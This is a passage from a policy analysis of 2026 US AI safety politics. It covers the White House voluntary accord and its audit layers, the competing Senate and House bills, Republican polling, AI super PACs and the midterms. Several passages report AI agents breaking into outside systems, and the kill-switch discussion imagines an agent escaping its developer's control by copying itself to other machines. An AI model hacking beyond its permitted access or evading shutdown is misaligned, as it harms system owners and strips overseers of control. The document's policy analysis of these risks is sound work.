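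Coxon's resignation shows what some insiders believe about extinction, but it does not show that they are right. The break-ins are better evidence because they happened, but they are evidence of a smaller danger.

### Trump, Johnson and Tillis

Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, Roll Call reported. Three months earlier he had signed an order to measure how well models can hack. The two positions are compatible if he worries about cyberattacks but doesn't believe AI poses a risk of extinction.

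His claim about existing powers is partly right. Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic showed that the government can use export law to take a model off the market within hours or days. But Congress wrote that law to control what foreigners can obtain, and it is poorly suited to an agent that escapes its developer's control in the United States.

Johnson thought the talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated. If the companies wanted to slow down, he said, "they should," but under a moratorium the country would lose its edge over China. However, a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together might break the antitrust laws, which restrict agreements between competitors to limit output. A government can solve both problems, but Johnson did not want it to. His point about China is stronger, since an American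 rule would not bind Chinese developers, who were only months behind.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring from the Senate, rejected the word "hoax" and disagreed with Trump about whether the danger was real. But he agreed with Trump that companies should go first. He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, and then to decide what consequences a company should face for breaking the rules. Congress could write some of those rules into law. Tillis was not an enthusiast for regulation, and in 2025 he had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws.

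Most Republican senators seemed in no hurry. Several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on September 15. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, did not see a proposal ready for a vote.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Johnson had said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House, and the meeting took place over lunch on September 29. The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Trump signed the document that came out of the lunch, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but Amazon did not sign, and neither did Microsoft.

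Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. The accord starts with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then lists four "layers of controls and audits."

1. Each company must have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways."
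2. An internal team must make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended."
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors must oversee all this and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The first layer covers more than Trump's June order, which dealt only with hacking ability and with access shortly before release. A model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, and the signatories accepted responsibility for that period too. They also agreed that they should check a model's alignment, which Lutnick had left out of CAISI's list of tasks in 2025. But the text sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or keep it off the market.

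The arrangement resembles financial auditing. A listed company has its own accounting controls, outside accountants examine its books, and a committee of independent directors hears from the accountants directly. After Enron collapsed, Congress decided these checks were not enough and in 2002 created a separate body to inspect audit firms. The signatories of the Joint Commitment adopted the internal checks and the outside auditor, but nobody inspects the auditor.

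Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from an accreditation rule, but her question is fair. A company can choose an evaluator that is inexperienced or depends on it for most of its income. Even a good evaluator may struggle because, as Krywko (2026) points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them.

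The phrase "operating as intended" is a bigger weakness. Suppose a company decides to test once a year whether its models can help with biological weapons, but releases a new model every month. An auditor could confirm that the yearly test happened as planned and report no problem. Under Jay Obernolte's June draft, auditors would also have judged whether the plan was good enough.

### What "morally binding" means

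Trump called the commitments "morally binding," and Duball noted that the White House announced no way of enforcing them. When a reporter asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people," Roll Call reported.

A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against businesses that deceive the public, and eight states made that kind of claim against OpenAI two weeks after the accord. A company that announced an outside audit and never held one would face a real legal risk, but one that hired a lenient auditor and ignored its advice would probably be safe. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would go after misuse of AI, but did not mention the commission. The three he named are better suited to catching criminals than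 to supervising developers.

Trump also told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools and would soon name a new official to lead White House AI policy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who might serve on the board, and it is unclear whether he has since set it up. Without a statute, the board could advise agencies or ask them to use their existing powers, but it could not create new duties for developers.

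The signatories and some of Trump's allies disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text allows for either view, since it says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time.

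Congress has not codified the accord's terms. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken toward them. Amodei wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and the accord relies on their willingness without requiring them to do so.

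### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

While Trump was meeting the executives, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would need safety plans and would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

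Those deadlines are not especially strict. California's SB 53 already gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The review period is more demanding because it would last 45 days, compared with 30 in Trump's June order, and it would be compulsory. If models were released as often as they were in the spring, the board would be reviewing about three at any time.

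Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety but Warner would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges." He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner."

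The complaint about haste seems reasonable, since Warner's bill did not yet have a number and senators use unanimous consent for a disputed bill mainly to make the other side object in public. The complaint is less convincing coming from Cruz, who chaired the committee that would normally have examined the bill and had been negotiating his own bill for weeks. Warner also said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing.

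Cruz's case for judges is better. An official who can block a model with an unpublished letter, as the Commerce Department did in June, can also punish a company the president dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made this more than a theoretical worry. A judge would make the government produce evidence. The drawback is that a court may need weeks to understand a technical dispute, though judges can issue temporary orders within days when the danger is urgent.

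### The Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz talks

Cruz's bill came out of the self-certification bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had taken through committee in 2024. In July 2026 Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). People close to the talks later told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation. Klobuchar had announced the bill more than a month before he resigned, so the resignation probably sped it up rather than caused it.

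The draft they were discussing in September went well beyond the 2024 bill. Developers would have a "duty of care," a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models, with federal courts involved in the decision. The federal law would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

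Cruz's association with the draft is surprising because he had opposed Biden's AI order, which could not block anything. The duty of care is also close to the "reasonable care" standard in California's SB 1047, a bill that investors on the tech right had fought. A free-market Republican can defend the duty as an extension of ordinary negligence law, which Adam Thierer had always preferred to licensing. But a negligence suit normally follows an injury, while the secretary could demand proof before anything had gone wrong. The accounts of the draft came from aides and a lobbyist, so they do not establish that Cruz had accepted every part of it.

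The talks stalled quickly. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were divided over how far it should go. On September 15, Thune still called it the "right approach," but he wondered whether it would get "any traction." By the day of the White House lunch, the talks had stopped. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

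Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach and did not want Congress to override state laws with a weak federal standard. She wanted strong standards and independent testing. In October she published her own framework for catastrophic risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.

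### Competing plans in the House

House members had at least three ideas about what a federal law should do. Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted licensed auditors and incident reports in exchange for limits on state laws. Trahan told the Pro-Human AI Assembly in September that their bill should "just be the start" and that it would put responsibility for safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than in the national security agencies.

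Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, concentrated on emergencies. Their bill would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut a model down. This is technically easy for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June showed. The bill's advantage is that it would give officials explicit power to order a shutdown, so they would not have to stretch export law. But nobody can switch off an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and a switch would be of limited use against an agent that had copied itself to someone else's machines. Officials also have to know there is a problem before they can order a shutdown, so the power works best alongside a duty to report incidents.

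A House Democrat offered a third approach in October, with a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A single law could combine the three plans by having auditors look for problems early, letting officials stop a model in an emergency and giving victims a way to recover their losses.

Johnson did not commit to any of them. After the White House lunch he promised "steady hands at the wheel" and further deliberation. He also said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the report of the House's own AI task force, which Obernolte had chaired less than two years earlier. If so, that is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute, since Congress can tell an agency to keep the details up to date.

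### Self-regulation against binding rules

The case for self-regulation is mostly that AI companies understand their models better than outsiders do and can act faster than a legislature. Trump said it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. The six companies agreed on a text in one afternoon's meeting, while the Senate could not finish a bill in two months. Companies can also change their tests as soon as they learn something new, which a legislature cannot do. In October, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute made the free-market case in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026). He welcomed the accord as a path toward a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step," though he thought it left other questions about frontier AI open.

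Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. A developer whose agents break into its customers' systems will soon lose customers. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned," and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions."

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that this would be enough for companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history." OpenAI was reportedly still looking for at least $30 billion from private investors. The companies that signed would also bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe, because a firm can lose no more than it owns and the damage could be many times that.

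On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI evidently had employees who saw the danger, which is roughly what the accord's second layer asks for. But it lacked someone with the power and the will to act on their warnings. The fourth layer might have helped, because the warnings would have reached independent directors as well as executives. But the directors could have made the same decision in private without breaking the accord.

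Binding rules would not necessarily have prevented the attack either. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and lets California's attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, yet the incidents happened. The effect of such a law depends largely on how officials apply it, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. A review before release, as in Warner's bill, would miss harm that a model does during training.

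The strongest argument for a statute is that it would apply to every developer. Under the accord, a careful company loses ground to a careless one, and companies that did not sign have promised nothing. Some of the industry wants a law for the same reason. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that the government should have to test frontier models before release and that it is time to make this "mandatory under the rule of law." Vance's warning about regulatory capture still applies, though limiting the requirement to the few most advanced models, as Microsoft proposes, would reduce that problem.

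Under Tillis's plan, companies would write the standards and Congress would then enforce some of them, combining the industry's knowledge with a penalty for cheating. The companies wrote the standards in the accord, but enforcement needed Republican leaders willing to bring a bill to the floor.

### The lame-duck session

On November 3, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days that followed, and Smith suggested that investors were expecting a change in AI policy. Share prices fall for many reasons, so the drop is weak evidence of which laws will pass.

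Republicans controlled the agenda until the new Congress met, and the result gave them a reason to hurry. Cruz would lose his chairmanship in January, and Cantwell was next in line for it. A bill negotiated with Klobuchar in December was likely to be less strict than anything Cantwell would write. But it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats who expected to be in a stronger position within weeks had less reason to settle. Schatz had said in September that Congress should take up AI safety in the lame-duck session, or sooner if a catastrophe occurred.

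By December, attention had largely moved to the next Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described bills on everything from copyright to kill switches that were still in committee. Republican leaders did reach an AI agreement that session, on chip sales to China, and put it in the annual defense bill. An Associated Press headline summarized the Democrats' focus: *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

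With control of Congress, Democrats will be able to hold hearings, call executives to testify and choose which bills get a vote. To pass a law regulating AI, they will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Republicans who want binding rules may therefore have more influence in 2027 than they did in the majority, when their own leaders could keep their bills off the floor.

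The administration continued to handle some dangers through private requests. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

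The request contrasted sharply with Johnson's view that companies don't need the government to tell them to slow down. Discretion makes sense because publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it helps thieves and foreign spies. But the agency also intercepts foreign communications, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay unrepaired. The request also went to only two companies, and another company could still find the same flaw.

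## Republican voters, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI companies and their critics spent tens of millions of dollars. Polls support a weaker version of Tim Estes's claim that the populists and their allies make up most of Trump's base. Most Republicans think AI is moving too fast and the government has done too little to regulate it. But they care more than Democrats do about staying ahead of other countries, and the economy mattered more to voters than AI.

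### Worry about AI

Until about 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, including independents who lean toward each party, said they were more concerned (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). Republican concern had fallen 9 points in two years, while Democratic concern had risen 5.

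Democrats are now clearly more worried than Republicans about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, in which 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly. Only 8 percent of all adults polled said it was developing too slowly. A YouGov poll in July had found a smaller partisan gap, with 56 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats saying AI was developing too quickly.

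Republicans expect AI to do more harm in some areas than in others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026, about AI's effects over the next ten years. Among Republicans, 65 percent expected a negative effect on privacy, 57 percent on children's safety online and 50 percent on jobs, but 36 percent on the country as a whole. In the center's previous survey, in February and March, 57 percent of Republicans expected AI to help medical research. 21 percent worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. These answers help explain why Republican legislators have found it easier to pass laws on chatbots and children than to follow Hawley on jobs.

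In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they disagreed about whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). In a June survey of 3,488 adults, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

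### Regulation, and trust in the government to do it

In its summer survey, the Annenberg center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among Republicans, 58 percent said too little and 9 percent said too much, compared with 80 and 8 percent of Democrats. Few Republican voters therefore share the belief, common among free-market Republicans in Washington, that AI already faces too much regulation. But people who answered "too little" may have been thinking of deepfakes or chatbots for children, so the result does not show that 58 percent want the government to test frontier models.

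Gallup asked more directly about the choice between safety and speed in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological rivalry with China. In that survey, 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, point out that Gallup did not ask which rules people meant. Among all adults, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48 percent wanted the government to do so. Those preferences are closer to Obernolte's outside auditors than to Hawley's Energy Department program.

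Republican voters are less attached to state regulation than the fight over preemption might suggest. In the Annenberg center's February and March survey of 1,330 adults, 47 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15 percent preferred the states, and 37 percent were unsure. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a national standard, but the center did not ask whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI while passing no rules of its own, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

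Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to a February survey of 5,119 adults in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that since 2024 this share has fallen from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and risen from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats.

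Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a similar reversal in confidence that AI itself will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, it rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans and fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, and the simplest explanation is that many people trust AI policy more when their own party runs it. If so, Republicans' trust could fall again under a Democratic president.

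Polls by campaign groups need more caution. The AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that mandatory safety standards won every choice that included them. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats in an AI Policy Institute poll supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. The question mentioned no cost, which makes a review easier to support.

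But pollsters without that interest have also found broad support for regulation. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public interest first. In September, 64 percent of likely voters told Rasmussen Reports, a firm popular with conservatives, that the government needs to regulate AI, while 26 percent preferred to leave it to the free market (Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*).

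### How the question changes the answer

Two overlapping polls on data centers show how much the choice of answers matters. From March 2 to 18, 2026, Gallup asked people whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence," and 71 percent were opposed and 27 percent in favor (Jones, 2026). Between February 17 and March 20, the Annenberg center asked about "the construction of new data centers in your area" and let people answer "neither." It found 49 percent opposed, 21 percent in favor and 30 percent neither.

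The surveys' overall results are far apart, but among people who took a side, nearly the same share were opposed, 70 percent in the Annenberg survey and 72 percent in Gallup's. Among Republicans, Gallup (2026) found 63 percent opposed. The Annenberg center found 39 percent, or 58 percent when those who chose neither are left out.

The middle option may not fully explain the difference. Strong opponents should not choose it, yet Gallup found 48 percent strongly opposed and the Annenberg center only 31 percent. Gallup's question also mentioned AI, which may have strengthened some respondents' opposition. In March, the available polling could therefore support conflicting claims about whether most Republicans opposed local data centers.

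Answers about which party people trust on AI also depend on the options a poll offers. In April, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and they chose the Democrats by 51 to 46 percent. Support for each party was less than half as high in the AP-NORC poll, which let people reject both. In that poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

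The Annenberg center repeated its data center question in the summer, mostly to the same people, and the unchanged wording makes the comparison more reliable. Republican opposition rose from 39 to 54 percent in about four months. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 53 to 58 percent. Republicans' views on data centers near their homes evidently changed much faster than their views on AI regulation in general.

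It is harder to tell which arguments persuade Republican voters. In April, Change Research asked voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even with that tradeoff. This suggests that warnings about falling behind China carry less weight with Republican voters than with Republican members of Congress. But a forced choice doesn't show whether an argument changed anyone's mind. To learn that, researchers would have to give different arguments to randomly chosen groups of Republicans and compare their answers.

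### The super PACs

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future is the largest one opposed to strict AI regulation. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Reports of its fundraising range from more than $75 million in an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026) to $125 million in GZERO Media, probably because some count pledges or affiliated committees and others do not.

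The opposing network is Public First, led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Both networks support candidates from both parties, so a donor can try to influence AI policy whichever party wins.

Leading the Future mostly looked for Republican candidates who already agreed with it. It announced $600,000 for Jay Feely in a competitive House primary in Arizona, according to a news report that the advocacy group Encode reposted. It also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where outgoing governor Ron DeSantis wanted tighter rules on AI.

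The most expensive primary was for a Democratic congressional nomination in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million from groups supporting him and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take direction from either side.

Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. It had also sent more than $30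 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

The AI super PACs' largest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost too (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

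### What wins and losses can show

A super PAC can easily produce a high success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million, $170 million of it from crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI.

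The losses are not much better evidence. Republicans lost across the country in November, and those whom Leading the Future supported might have lost by more without its money. Voters also may not have known that AI was at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, advertisements from the AI and crypto groups mentioned their industries only occasionally and mostly promised to fight Trump. A voter who saw one and chose the other candidate was not rejecting the industry's position on AI.

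Public First advertised for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a sponsor of chip export controls, and he won. But Fairshake also spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent because it valued Ricketts's seat on the banking committee, so neither group can claim to have decided the race.

Campaign money can influence legislators without swaying any voters, because legislators may avoid positions that would attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. White argues that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from that fear. If so, the November losses may matter most for how willing members are to defy the AI industry, which election returns cannot measure.

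### The votes on data centers

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centers in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure." Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' complaints.

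Harwood is in a state that Trump won by more than 30 points, but it is one small town, so exit polls are better evidence of what Republicans thought. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area. The local results probably overstate opposition elsewhere, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized.

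On AI, Republican voters disagree most directly with the administration about data centers, whose construction it has tried to speed up since its 2025 Action Plan. Humans First, a group chaired by the Tea Party organizer Amy Kremer, protested against data centers and said it spoke for Trump's base. People familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*). Voters can oppose data centers because they are noisy or might raise electricity bills without having an opinion on tests for frontier models.

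### AI and the midterm result

In March, Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) predicted that AI would become more important politically before the midterms. The prediction was partly right. More than half of voters told CBS News that data centers were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reported that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned with the economy and strongly preferred Democrats on that issue. Smith and two co-authors wrote in Lawfare that AI was "rarely the headline issue" of the campaign.

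In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, published in TIME, Chow (2026) gives AI a larger role and argues that anger over data centers helped fuel Democratic victories. In the CBS exit poll, most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, which fits this argument. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers. In the Annenberg center's summer survey, 69 percent of Democrats opposed them, compared with 54 percent of Republicans, so the exit poll pattern would appear even if the issue changed no votes. Most Republicans who disliked data centers still voted Republican. A few who did not could have decided a close race, but a national exit poll cannot identify them.

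Voters who wanted to punish a party over AI also had no obvious target. The Institute for Family Studies noted that some Republicans, including Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, campaigned against large technology companies. Democrats were divided over how far to restrict data centers.

AI may have hurt Republicans more through the economy than as a separate issue. In the Annenberg center's February and March survey, 31 percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs. A voter who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill may well tell an exit pollster that the cost of living was the main issue.

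## What the party's change has meant for AI safety politics

Trump's victory in November 2024 alarmed many people who work on AI safety, because he had promised to repeal the one federal order that dealt with frontier models. Others thought a Republican administration might be better for AI safety than its critics feared. Several well-informed observers made predictions within weeks of the election, and two years of orders, bills and incidents have tested most of them.

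### The forecasts of late 2024

Askonas expected existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy or permanently cripple humanity, to be a low priority. He told Lee that a senior Republican such as Vance would put China first, then censorship, then the economy, and perhaps a few other things before AI safety. He said extinction was "not very compelling" in Washington as a reason to act. He was right about the administration. Vance's Paris speech and the order on "woke AI" fit his ranking, and in September 2026 Trump was still calling the danger a hoax. Officials did address hacking and biological weapons, but those could do enormous damage without threatening everyone. The forecast fits Congress less well, since by 2026 even Cruz was discussing a duty to prevent catastrophic risks.

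He also expected harm to children to move state legislators far more than any argument about extinction. Dean Ball, Lee's co-host, agreed, saying that many AI policy people had read about the death of Megan Garcia's son, concluded that the model had not caused it, and missed how strongly the story would motivate lawmakers. This forecast held up well. Cruz's compromise on the moratorium and Trump's order against state AI laws both made exceptions for child safety, and by March 2026 the president was accepting some regulation with "nods toward child safety," according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. But concern for children did more to stop a federal law than to pass one, as the GUARD Act never reached the Senate floor.

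Askonas's third forecast was that "some event" could awaken apocalyptic fears and change the politics of AI quite quickly. He had in mind an industrial accident or a heartrending story, and ruled out a model that suddenly improved itself. The politics did change quickly, but the cause was a product announcement in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. Nobody had been hurt, yet within weeks officials who a year earlier had "all but sneered" at AI safety, in the words of Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, were reconsidering. The break-ins by AI agents later that year, which were much closer to the accident Askonas had imagined, led to hearings, bills and a voluntary accord, but no statute.

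He wrongly expected tighter controls on chip sales to China. Ball had doubts at the time, pointing out that Trump had told an interviewer in July 2024 that export controls were not his style and that he preferred tariffs. Trump's remarks predicted his chip policy better than his appointments did.

Ball's more ambitious argument was that Republicans were "far better positioned" than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he blamed Democrats for using every policy to advance all their other goals. He argued that if someone persuaded Republicans that the risks deserved study, they could hire good technical staff, leave them alone to work, and build partnerships with the leading companies. He called this an opportunity rather than a prediction.

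Some of what Dean Ball described has happened. CAISI tests models for weapons and hacking abilities under agreements with their developers, without any mandate on bias in hiring or lending. The Action Plan also proposed research into how models work and how to control them, though Ball was its main drafter and so helped bring about the outcome he had described. But Republicans also attached their own causes to AI policy. They told NIST to remove diversity and climate change from its risk framework, wrote a political test for the models agencies buy, and tried to use broadband grants to stop state AI laws. In June 2026 the administration issued an order on hacking, which Ball called "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" and a mistake that prepared the way for licensing, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining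 OpenAI* reports that he has since joined OpenAI to build a frontier policy team.

No one can check his comparison with Democrats, because there was no Harris administration. Biden's order had also kept its safety tests separate from its civil rights measures, so the Republican advantage is unproven.

In late 2024, some AI safety advocates predicted that national security would dominate AI policy, followed by economic interests, and recommended projects that served both, such as tracking chips to prevent smuggling. They doubted that Trump would sign a safety treaty and expected him to favor self-regulation by industry. These predictions were mostly accurate, but the advocates were too hopeful about Musk, who they thought might make Trump more cautious. Musk was one of three men who spoke to Trump shortly before the president called off the May 2026 signing, although what he said is not public.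 The advocates also thought the Defense Department might become an ally once the danger looked credible. Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos, but he also penalized Anthropic for keeping limits of its own.

### What the older network's decline changed

Before 2016, a small group of legislators, staff and think-tank scholars set the Republican position on technology. The group still exists but has lost much of its influence over the party, and this has affected AI safety in at least three ways.

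The party's change weakened the opposition to AI regulation. In the 2025 fight over the moratorium, Thierer supplied the idea and Cruz the bill, so the network could still produce a policy, but it could no longer win enough votes to pass it. Four Republican senators and the Democrats were enough to defeat the moratorium. The tech right, a newer opponent of regulation, did not save it. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, says in *The Devil You Know* that the tech right "ducked out early" once the fight became prominent and looked like a defeat. A more disciplined party might well have passed the moratorium, and California and New York might then have had no frontier safety laws to enforce.

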